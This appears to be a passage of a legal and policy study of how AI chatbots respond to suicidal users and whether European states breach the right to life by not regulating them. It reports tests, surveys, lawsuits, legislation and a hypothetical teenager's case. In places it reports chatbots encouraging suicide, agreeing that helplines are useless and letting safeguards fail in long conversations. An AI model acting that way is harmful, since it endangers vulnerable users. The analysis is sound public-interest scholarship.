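A person in crisis often turns down the first offer of help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. In each of 2,550 conversations, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, kept refusing outside help for as long as the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

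Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 stopped almost at once, with an average of 0.01. The researchers could compare an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and in all five pairs the newer version stopped sooner. The average for OpenAI's two pairs fell by about half.

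A chatbot can keep recommending help without giving good care. When users refused help, Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its recommendation and asked about their safety in only 2% of replies. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time, and in 76% of conversations it recommended help again after the change of subject. Suicide prevention courses teach volunteers to find out why a person does not want help, but hardly any chatbot did this. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 2% asked about the obstacles.

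Nepal and colleagues also found that the chatbots that stopped recommending help earliest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. That combination is worrying for an isolated person, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody has established how persistently a chatbot should recommend help. The user in their tests was also a script with no age or history, and they too tested the models outside the companies' apps.

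The two 2026 studies would rank the products very differently. Claude models did best on the first test, which measured whether chatbots notice scattered signs of distress, but on the second they were among the first to stop recommending help. Grok did badly on the first test, though a later version was among the most persistent in recommending help on the second. A regulator that relied on only one of the studies could approve a product with a serious weakness that the other had found.

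Both teams used language models to grade the replies, and in each case one researcher checked a small sample by hand. This method seems reasonably sound, since Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found that an automated grader generally reached the same conclusions as clinicians using a detailed scoring guide. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, above the 0.70 that researchers usually accept.

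Without such a guide, experts disagree more. In a study that Peart cites, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritised safety and others prioritised keeping the person engaged. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A court could therefore be confident that a chatbot should not help a person plan their death, but much less confident about how many times the chatbot should mention a helpline.

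### How many Europeans confide in chatbots

Ofcom published its largest set of figures on the subject on 24 November 2026, in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) and a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online safety group. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

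Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* also reports that 64% of adults had used a chatbot and 35% of the children who used one did so daily. It gives the 81% figure for children aged 11 to 17, not 8 to 17, so the age range is uncertain.

Other British surveys produced much higher figures for emotional use. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the think tank Autonomy, reports that two in five people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. In a survey of 2,028 people that Peart cites, 33% had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 31% of regular users sought personal and emotional support.

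Much of the difference comes from age and wording. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, make the same point about American figures, which range from 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania to 72% of teenagers who have used a chatbot as a companion. As Children of the Digital Age notes, a child who asks a chatbot for advice may not think of this as company. Ofcom's 9% therefore does not show that few children discuss their problems with chatbots.

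Ipsos BVA surveyed young Europeans for the French data protection authority CNIL and the health insurance group VYV. Among the 475 French respondents who had used AI for personal problems, 46% sometimes regarded it as a therapist. CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026) reports that the share was 70% among those who used it for such problems every day. A third of young French AI users talked to it about their personal lives at least once a week.

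Some of these people are already patients. Among the French respondents seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist, 62% told Ipsos BVA they found it easy to discuss their problems with an AI tool. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) cites a Dutch study in which 38% of 771 adults with a current or past mental health condition had discussed their symptoms with AI. Health services could learn about this by asking their patients.

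European evidence is still patchy. In May 2026, the policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (2026) concluded that robust epidemiological data did not yet exist. In July, the European Commission's *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026) announced that the Commission's researchers were studying how young people across the EU use chatbots for emotional support.

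### Evidence that chatbots help

Many distressed users say chatbots help them. The charity Mental Health UK surveyed 2,000 adults in late 2025 and found that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

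Roughly 150 people in the sample credited a chatbot with averting a crisis, and about 70 blamed one for dangerous thoughts. These figures do not prove that chatbots do more good than harm. The two groups may overlap, averting a crisis is not equivalent to provoking dangerous thoughts, nobody can be sure what would have happened without the chatbot, and people who died could not take part.

Young Americans are even more positive about chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) found that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it at least somewhat helpful. Most of them (63.3%) had told nobody that they used one. This complicates regulation, because parents and doctors cannot correct bad advice they don't know about, but a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide might cut some users off from the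 only place where they had mentioned it.

People can feel helped by a chatbot without being safer. Peart and her colleagues cite experiments in which people rated replies from AI as more empathetic than replies from humans. They also cite a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot, but participants decided how much to use them, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

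### Why counting deaths cannot show the effect

More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*). In a population of about eight billion, this is roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of every 800 million people would die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. For a service with a billion weekly users, the figure would be about 1,700 a week.

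These figures are approximate because suicide rates vary between countries and chatbot users are not a random sample of the world's population. For example, very young children, who rarely die by suicide, lower the world average but hardly use ChatGPT.

Nobody knows how many people who die by suicide had discussed it with a chatbot. If one in twenty of those 72,000 had done so, there would be 3,600 such deaths a year, about 70 a week. The two dozen or so cases against OpenAI in California by July 2026 are compatible with chatbots causing deaths, making no difference or saving many lives. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review of press coverage, describes severe crises after intensive use, but press reports cannot show how many similar users came to no harm.

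National statistics would not settle the matter either, because a 1% rise or fall in suicides would be hard to detect. If chatbots increased suicides by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year among 800 million users, but only 50 more in a country with 5,000 suicides a year. Chance alone typically moves a yearly total of that size by about 70 (the square root of 5,000), and changes in the economy, the health service or the way coroners record deaths can move it further.

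Comparing users with non-users introduces a different error. People who turn to AI for emotional support are already more distressed and lonelier than others, as CRÉDOC found in France. They would probably have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots were helping them, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who do not need it.

### Studies that could measure it

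Researchers could compare the chats of people who died with those of living chatbot users of the same age, sex and psychiatric history. If certain replies, such as encouragement to keep a plan secret, were much more common among those who died, this would be evidence of a link, though not conclusive, because people who are closer to suicide may ask questions that lead to worse replies.

Product changes offer researchers a better opportunity because, when a company replaces one version with another, users in crisis get a different chatbot for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. Researchers could compare hospital admissions for self-harm just before and just after the change, or between places that received the new version on different dates. The change must be large enough to matter and must not coincide with another influence on self-harm, such as a famous person's death.

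The strongest study design is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which version. Researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous, but they could compare two promising safeguards, such as a chatbot that repeats a helpline number and one that asks why the user does not want to call. Nepal and colleagues note that experiments have not yet shown which approach leads more people to seek help.

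Such trials need many participants because suicide is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9 to 8.1 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial of ordinary users would need about 17 million people in each group. If researchers studied only users with explicit signs of suicidal intent, and 1% of these would otherwise die by suicide within a year, about 150,000 people in each group would be enough. Counting hospital treatment for self-harm as an outcome too would reduce the number further, because it is more common than suicide.

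Only the largest companies have that many users, and they do not normally know who later went to hospital or died. Health services know this, but not which chatbot their patients used. Researchers would need a law or an agreement that let them link the two sets of records under strict privacy safeguards, without giving the companies or the health services each other's files.

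## What governments did once warned, 2023 to 2026

Under Article 2, a government's response to a danger is evidence of which protective measures were available, and ministers' explanations can prove what they knew. For chatbots, the earliest such evidence comes from Italy, eight weeks before newspapers reported the Belgian death.

### Italy and Replika

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' personal data through its companion app, Replika. Luka advertised Replika as a virtual friend that could improve a user's mood. The Garante thought this created particular risks for children and emotionally fragile people. It also objected that the app did not check users' ages and gave children unsuitable replies. It later suspended the order on conditions, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because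 the age checks were still deficient.

The case was about privacy and children, so it is weak evidence that Italy foresaw suicides, but much better evidence of what a state could do. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies throughout the European Union and Britain kept almost unchanged after Brexit. Regulators in all these countries could have taken similar action in 2023. But data protection law mainly governs whether a company may use a depressed person's messages, not how its chatbot should answer them.

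### The European Union's two laws

After the death in March 2023, a Belgian working group had hoped to change the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Someone with long-term depression may count as disabled under this rule, but a person in a sudden crisis probably would not. A regulator would also have to prove that the chatbot had distorted the user's behaviour, which is hard to do from a conversation alone.

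Another part of the Act may matter more for Article 2, because it could give public authorities information that only the company holds. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These can include deaths that an AI system indirectly led to. However, the EU is not a party to the Convention, and the reports reach national authorities only where appropriate. A family would still have to show what their own government knew or should have asked.

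Since August 2026 companies have also had to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 at the earliest. The delay has little effect on ordinary chatbots, which are not on the high-risk list.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates online platforms and search engines. Once the Commission designates a service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, it must assess and reduce risks to users' mental and physical well-being. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, so a companion app that offers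 only private conversations with a chatbot fits the definition poorly.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has the same difficulty. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had designed it for social media and search engines. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

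- users can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases for its answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Whether the Act covers a chatbot therefore depends on its features, not on how it treats people in crisis. A companion app that answers only from its own model is outside the Act, but a similar app that also searches the web is covered.

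The gap became clear in early 2026, when people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where Grok was available, but decided in February not to investigate xAI, the company that provides the standalone Grok app. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributes that decision to the Act's definitions.

Ofcom mentioned the death of Megan Garcia's son in an open letter to online services in November 2024, so by December 2025 it had known of a danger to life for more than a year. That month it said reports that chatbots had encouraged suicide were shocking, and that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. A complaint about the gap in those powers therefore belongs under the framework duty.

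### What British ministers said in late 2025

In July 2025 a House of Commons committee concluded that the Act was "already out of date" and failed to deal adequately with generative AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The government declined the committee's request for legislation. On 12 November the committee's chair complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025).

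The clearest admission came from Baroness Merron, a health minister, on 4 November. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates, quotes her as recognising the potential risks of chatbots, "particularly when people seek support during moments of acute distress". She said the Act already placed duties on the services it covered, and linked any further intervention to evidence from monitoring how the Act worked.

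Eight days later Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for online safety, was asked about individual tragedies. He said the cases were "very much in our minds" and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had commissioned work on possible gaps (Westminster Brief, *Online Safety*). On 3 December Kendall told MPs that new legislation might be necessary (Hersey, 2025, *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*). She also urged Ofcom to take "immediate action" under its existing powers (UKTN, 2025, *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots*). A week after that, Narayan was still asking MPs to point out gaps.

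After these statements, a British government could hardly claim ignorance, as Malta did over asbestos. But not every expression of concern admits a risk to life. CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) reports that Kendall was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI, a much broader problem than suicide. In *Suresh*, the English judge gave little legal weight to a chief executive's words about the risk to doctors' lives. Merron's statement is harder to discount, because she was answering a question about suicidal users and described the group whose safety was at issue.

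### Two proposals in Parliament

In February 2026 the prime minister promised to close the loophole, and the UK government said it would force all chatbot providers to follow the Act's duties on illegal content. Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, welcomed the promise and said it had sent ministers a policy brief on unregulated chatbots the week before.

The government proposed a power to extend the Act later through regulations. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted criminal offences written into the law at once. In the Lords on 18 March 2026, she objected that the government's power covered only illegal content and did not define a chatbot. She also said that families had nobody to turn to, because Ofcom did not handle individual complaints and the police did not regard a chatbot as a suspect. She reminded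 peers that Megan Garcia had come to Parliament on 5 March to talk about her son's death. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that the minister asked for "breathing space" to consult.

Kidron's text, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, was much more specific than the government's. It criminalised supplying a chatbot that produced illegal content, or content harmful to children when the user was under 18. Companies had to test their chatbots, assess and reduce the risks, and publish annual reports on their compliance. If a user asked for information about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot had to refer them to Samaritans or another qualified service. Individuals could ask a court for an order to prevent serious harm, and Ofcom had to consider quickly whether to seek restrictions on a chatbot that posed an imminent risk to life. The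 maximum sentence was five years in prison, though a company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps.

The Lords approved both proposals, voting 83 to 64 for the government's power, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Commons then rejected Kidron's offences and offered a progress report instead. On 16 April the Lords gave way by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said the disagreement was about the most effective and enforceable method, not the aim.

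A future applicant could use this history to show that Parliament had a detailed set of measures in front of it. Rejecting them does not by itself breach Article 2, because the state can choose between different kinds of protection.

### What the 2026 Act allows

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. Section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as priorities. They can apply the existing duties on illegal content to AI services and give Ofcom powers to investigate and fine the providers. Chatbot companies have no new duties under section 248 until ministers make regulations. Section 249 requires only a progress report by the end of 2026.

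Section 247 will require coroners to tell Ofcom within five working days about most deaths of children aged 5 to 17 that they must investigate, unless the child's use of internet services is irrelevant. Ofcom can then order companies to preserve the child's data. Ministers had not brought the main duty into force when they activated other parts of the Act in June. The duty would have been useful in an investigation such as the Luca Walker inquest, where the police had to recover the conversation from his phone.

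A second law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, received royal assent on the same day. It lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that ministers must use this power as they consider appropriate after a consultation. In June, Kendall announced a ban on social media for under-16s and on sexualised chatbots for under-18s. The chatbot ban would not cover a general assistant that a child uses for homework and then confides in.

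### The Council of Europe and the December consultation

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, three of them from member states, to enter into force. States that join must assess and manage AI's risks to human rights, but they may choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty sets no rules for chatbots. In a case about the right to life, it would mainly help the Strasbourg judges interpret what European states now expect of one another.

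The Council of Europe's biomedicine committee discussed chatbots and young people on 5 June 2026. The organisation reports that no single set of rules covered chatbots adequately, and that representatives of health apps said such products were entering the market without prior assessment or clear liability. Speakers asked for clearer labels and for regulation that kept pace with the products. The meeting produced no binding rules, but because the committee's members come from governments, officials across Europe would find it difficult to say they had not heard about the gap in regulation.

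On 8 December 2026 the British government published its consultation on AI chatbots. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport accepts that some chatbots can produce content that encourages or assists suicide, and that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections. It also recognises that harm is hard to spot because chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers were asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap. They propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom, which could fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the regulations will go to Parliament later that year.

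### Suicide-related replies that would remain legal

Under English law, a person who encourages or assists suicide commits a crime only if they intend to encourage or assist it. A company that releases a chatbot does not normally have that intention, and a machine has no intention that a court could examine. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* warns that a regulated service has no duty to act on output that does not meet the definition of illegal content.

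Ministers could deal with this problem under section 248, which lets them rewrite any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions bots or automated tools. For example, they could change the test for a chatbot's reply to whether the same words would be illegal if a person had written them with the necessary intention. They could not use the power to regulate replies that would be legal under that test.

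Deliberately encouraging suicide is a crime, so Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) is too simple in giving material that encourages suicide as an example of dangerous but legal output. More importantly, it omits the Online Safety Act's children's duties, which do not depend on intention. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that services must keep children from material promoting or encouraging suicide. Section 248 does not allow ministers to extend these duties.

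The table applies both sets of duties to four kinds of reply that resemble those in recent lawsuits, inquests and tests.

| Chatbot's reply | Duties on illegal content | Children's duties, if they applied |
|---|---|---|
| Urges a user to carry out a plan to die | Yes, if the regulations resolve the problem of intention | Yes |
| Gives instructions after the user offers an innocent reason for asking | Doubtful, because a person who answered might not intend to assist a suicide | Yes |
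| Agrees that helplines are useless and that nobody else understands | Normally no | Uncertain |
| Overlooks signs of distress spread across a conversation | No | Probably no |

The Act would not protect an adult from most of these replies. Rules on illegal content also apply to each message separately, whereas several families say the harm developed over weeks of conversation. Banning legal replies would raise free expression problems, but the law could require a working crisis procedure without forbidding any particular words.

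### Crisis procedures and reports in American law

Two American states already require companion chatbots to have safeguards for users at risk of suicide. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits companies from operating a companion chatbot without a published procedure for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

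From July 2027, Californian companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many such referrals they made. The reports may not contain information that identifies users. A European government that copied this reporting rule would learn how often each product detects a crisis.

These laws are better evidence that the measures are feasible than that they save lives. A rising number of referrals could mean that more users are in crisis, that the software detects them better, or that it gives out a helpline number whenever somebody mentions death. California's definition focuses on products that can sustain a relationship with the user, so companies may dispute whether it covers general assistants. A useful European law would cover general assistants and require companies to publish their error rates as well as their referral numbers.

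### The case for waiting

The British government's best argument is that a hurried law could be both too broad and hard to enforce. Kidron's definition of a chatbot covered almost any AI system that could hold a conversation, and some of her offences were vague, such as supplying a chatbot whose content was "detrimental to equality of treatment". Companies might also have made their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide to avoid prosecution, and Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* links the growing reliance on chatbots partly to long waits for mental health care.

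The evidence was also incomplete, both on chatbots' overall effect on suicides and on how a chatbot should respond when a user refuses help. A detailed rule written for the models of 2025 could have locked a poor method into law.

In November 2026 Lorna Woods, an internet law professor who helped to devise the approach behind the Online Safety Act, warned a Lords committee that replacing it with something entirely new would discourage companies from complying with the present rules and cause further delay (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee's chair had just cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties to protect them began, which suggests that passing a law is not enough to reduce harm quickly.

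These arguments justify caution about criminal offences and detailed rules on how chatbots reply. They are much weaker against a duty to report statistics, preserve evidence or submit a product for testing. Such duties would have produced the information that ministers said they needed, and Britain could have introduced them while it consulted on the rest. Instead, more than seven months passed between the new power and the consultation on how to use it.

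## Applying the test at three dates: March 2023, October 2025 and December 2026

Suppose that Nora, aged 17, lives with her parents in a European state that has joined the Convention. Every evening for six weeks she talks to an American company's general-purpose chatbot, at first about homework and then about wanting to die. The company's software flags 60 of her messages as possible signs of self-harm, but nobody at the company reads them, and the chatbot keeps replying. Her parents, teachers and doctor notice nothing, and no public authority has heard of her. She takes her own life, and her parents find the conversations on her laptop.

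Their chance of winning a case against the state depends partly on when she dies. The facts are the same on 31 March 2023, 31 October 2025 and 15 December 2026, but officials knew more about chatbots on each later date.

### Why the operational duty fails on every date

The operational duty requires knowledge of a real and immediate risk to Nora herself, and no public authority knew of one. In England the family would face a further obstacle, because the state had neither assumed responsibility for her nor controlled her.

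They could still argue that the authorities *ought* to have known about her. Stoyanova points out that this phrase can mean three different things, which the Court does not separate:

- what science had established at the time;
- what the authorities would have learned if they had done their job;
- what they should have concluded from information they already had.

The first concerns products and populations rather than one girl. The second would help only if the authorities' job included finding every suicidal user, and after the Telegram ruling a state could hardly read everyone's messages to do that. The third fails because no official file mentioned her.

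The analysis would be very different if Nora's state school had given her the chatbot and received its safety alerts, because a public authority would then have had the warning. In *İlbeyi Kemaloğlu and Meriye Kemaloğlu v. Turkey* (2012), a child froze to death after his school left him alone in a snowstorm, and the Court held that the duty to protect life extends to schools because young pupils are under their exclusive control. At 17, Nora would be less dependent on her school than a small child, but the school would know exactly who was in danger.

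### Whether the company's knowledge counts as the state's

The company held the 60 flags, but its knowledge is not the state's. International law attributes to a state the conduct of its own organs and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and a firm that sells subscriptions to the public is in neither group.

The European Court of Human Rights treated the priest who managed Louise O'Keeffe's school in the same way. Although he had received a complaint about her teacher in 1971, the Court accepted that until 1995 the state neither knew nor ought to have known that the teacher endangered her. But it also found that adequate action on the complaint could reasonably have been expected to prevent her abuse in 1973.

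A private body's knowledge does not count as the state's own, but a family can therefore still use it to show what officials would have learned from a proper reporting system. Nora's parents would use the 60 flags this way, to argue that the state should have required companies to act on such warnings or report them.

The government can reasonably reply that Ireland had entrusted a public task to the Church, whose schools most children had to attend, whereas no state has handed a public task to a chatbot company. The case about North Sea divers is a partial answer to this, because diving was commercial work. The Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway* explains that companies used rapid decompression tables because slower ones cost more.

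Norway could have found out what the companies' secret tables contained. The European Court of Human Rights noted that rules from 1978 let the Petroleum Directorate demand the table for any dive. The directorate did not review the tables because its employees did not understand them, which a Norwegian court found less than reassuring. The fastest table brought divers up from 1,000 feet almost a week sooner than the slowest. By 1984 the directorate itself had called such differences "disturbing", but it still did not tell the divers about them.

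On this evidence, a state cannot plead ignorance of something it could have learned with a simple request. Stoyanova explains that if judges considered only the information officials already had, a state could use its own failure to inquire as an excuse. But she also notes that this argument assumes a duty to inquire, which the applicant still has to establish. Looking for dangers costs money, and no government can investigate every product. The divers' case also has limits as a precedent, because Norway authorised the dives and knew that the tables were secret, the breach concerned private life and not the right to life, and two of the seven judges dissented.

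The most defensible rule is that officials must ask once they have a concrete reason and a lawful way to do so. Norway had both, but whether Nora's state did depends on the date.

### March 2023

The framework duty depends on knowledge of a general problem, and Stoyanova describes the applicant in such a case as someone who happens to represent everyone the problem affects.

On 31 March 2023, officials outside Belgium could have known of one man's death from newspaper reports published three days earlier. They could also have known that Italy had acted against Replika, mainly to protect children and their data. European officials had very little to read about how chatbots answer people in crisis, whereas Malta's health officials had hundreds of medical articles about asbestos.

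The claim therefore fails the knowledge requirement, as did the claim brought by the daughter of the British serviceman at Christmas Island. It would fail even against Belgium, whose minister had heard of the case the week before and set up a working group. The duty to regulate dangerous activities does not help the claim at this date, because no evidence yet showed that running a chatbot was dangerous.

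### October 2025

By 31 October 2025, the Raines' lawsuit was nine weeks old and OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. On 27 October, OpenAI had also estimated how many users show signs of planning suicide. A court could find that any European government with officials responsible for online safety had a concrete reason to ask questions by then.

The government could object that this evidence was American. In *O'Keeffe*, the Court gave no weight to an expert's comments about awareness of child abuse in the United Kingdom, because it needed "a country-specific assessment". But the Court did use British medical journals against Malta, whose doctors trained in Britain. Foreign evidence about a chatbot should be more relevant than foreign evidence about schools, since people in Nora's country use much the same product as people in California. The case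 would be easiest to make against Britain, where Ofcom had written about a chatbot-related death in November 2024 and a minister had answered a question about the Raines in September 2025.

Even so, her parents would probably lose. Nine weeks, or even the eleven months since Ofcom's letter, is a short time to devise new safety rules, particularly rules that affect speech. The Russian officials who ignored a damaged dam had perhaps a year, but they knew what needed repair, whereas in October 2025 nobody could say as confidently what a chatbot should do when a teenager refuses help.

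Her parents would have a stronger complaint if they argued only that the state had not asked the companies for any information. But they would have to explain how a request sent in September could have saved her by the end of October.

The argument that providing chatbots is a dangerous activity would be weak in 2025, since OpenAI's own figures implied that more than 99% of weekly users gave no explicit sign of suicidal planning. The Court would be unlikely to class chatbots with a methane-filled rubbish tip.

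### December 2026

By 15 December 2026, a government that followed the subject could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. An English inquest had heard how ChatGPT answered a boy hours before he died, nine American states had sued OpenAI, and researchers had published tests of current models. The British government had conceded in a consultation that chatbots can produce content that encourages suicide. The remaining dispute is about the quality of the state's response.

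Nearly sixteen months passed between the Raines' lawsuit and Nora's death, compared with 23 months between the experts' report and the explosion at Ümraniye. These intervals alone do not settle whether a state acted too slowly, because Turkey's regulations already required the missing gas-extraction system, whereas most European states would have had to write new law. A government that was still legislating could plausibly argue that it was within its margin of appreciation.

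That defence justifies the choice of legislation better than the delay. While they legislated, ministers could have commissioned tests, published a warning and asked companies how often their systems flagged children and what happened next. A state that had done these things would probably win, while one that had neither legislated nor investigated would probably lose if the parents could also prove causation. Britain falls between the two because Parliament had passed an enabling power but no new duties were in force.

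In December 2026 it is also easier to argue that providing a chatbot is a dangerous activity, especially for companion apps that companies market to lonely teenagers. Nora's parents do not need this label to win, and the Court has little reason to extend it to general assistants, since the ordinary framework duty already applies to them.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks six kinds of deployment evidence by how much they would help Nora's parents show that the state should have acted. The examples come from cases, data and tests up to her death in 2026.

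| Evidence, strongest first | What it proves | Who knew, and from when |
|---|---|---|
| Inquest finding (Luca Cella Walker) | How a chatbot in ordinary use answered a suicidal 16-year-old shortly before he died | The police from their investigation; the coroner and the public from 31 March 2026 |
| Controlled test (McBain, Peart, Nepal and their colleagues) | How often products fail under the same conditions, and that some do better than others | Readers of the research, from 2025 for single questions and late 2026 for long conversations |
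| Company statistic (OpenAI) | Roughly how many users show explicit signs of planning suicide | OpenAI first; everybody from 27 October 2025 |
| Lawsuit (the Raines) | That a family has made detailed allegations that quote the chats | Readers of the complaint from 26 August 2025; British ministers by September 2025 |
| Official survey (Ofcom) | How many children use chatbots, and for what | The regulator itself, and the public from 24 November 2026 |
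| Press report (La Libre) | That one death raises a question worth investigating | A Belgian minister the week before; the public from 28 March 2023 |

The inquest ranks first because it concerns a real death and a public authority had read the chatbot conversation. It cannot show how common such answers are. A controlled test can, but it cannot show that anyone died, so a court would be much more confident with both. The official survey ranks low because heavy use is not in itself a danger, even though the government could not deny knowing its own figures.

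A coroner's prevention report about a chatbot, sent to the responsible ministry, would outrank everything in the table, but none has appeared.

Press reports rank last as evidence, but they still have some value. Once several newspapers describe similar deaths, officials have a reason to look for better evidence, and whether they looked then matters more than the ranking.

### Whether a rule could have saved her

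Nora's parents must show a link between the state's failure and her death. Under *O'Keeffe*, it is enough that the state did not take a reasonably available measure with "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The Court has never specified how high the probability must be. If a measure would have given Nora a one-in-three chance of surviving, the claim would fail in a court that asked whether the measure would *probably* have saved her, but it could still meet the *O'Keeffe* test.

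A rule would have had to change what the chatbot did, and that change would have had to help Nora. The case that a rule would have changed the chatbot's behaviour is fairly strong, because tests show that some products handle distress much better than others. The case that this would have helped her is weak, because nobody has measured whether better replies prevent suicides. Her parents would do better to rely on a rule requiring a trained person to review her flagged messages and contact someone who could help, because they were in the next room and would have acted.

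The mildest measures, such as yearly statistics, are the easiest for a family to demand of a state, but they had the least chance of saving one girl. An alert to her parents had the best chance, but it is also the measure the state can most reasonably oppose on privacy grounds.

The divers' case offers a way round the difficulty. The European Court of Human Rights said only that openness about the tables "might conceivably have helped to eliminate sooner the use of rapid tables", not that it would have protected any particular diver. Nora's parents could similarly argue that statistics would have exposed a dangerous product and led the company to correct it. They would probably receive little compensation on this basis. Each diver received €8,000 for distress, but the Court awarded nothing for lost earnings because it saw no sufficient causal link between those losses and Norway's failings.

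A national court might dismiss the parents' civil claim for lack of causation without deciding the Convention claim. *Causation and Breach of Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2025) cites *Biba v. Albania*, a case about a schoolchild injured by another pupil during a break. The European Court of Human Rights made clear that a causal link too weak for civil liability under national law may still be enough to make a state responsible under the Convention.

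### The criticism that the tests are too loose

The predictions above assume that the Court applies its tests consistently. Stoyanova thinks it does not, and calls its inquiries into causation "chaotic and inconsistent". Her book lists the phrases the judges have used for the required connection, including "direct causal link", "strong enough link", "nexus" and "significant influence". She doubts that the different words reflect different standards.

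Stoyanova observes that judges often replace the harm with the risk of harm, which makes causation easier to find, as they did for the residents of the Land of Fires. She also observes that they can describe the state's failure broadly or narrowly. If the failure in Nora's case is "no effective protection for children who use chatbots", almost any suicide after a bad conversation seems connected to it. If it is "no rule requiring a human to read flagged messages within a day", Nora's parents must show that a reader would have recognised the danger in time. Stoyanova thinks a narrow description made it easier for the Grand Chamber to rule for Austria in *Kurt*.

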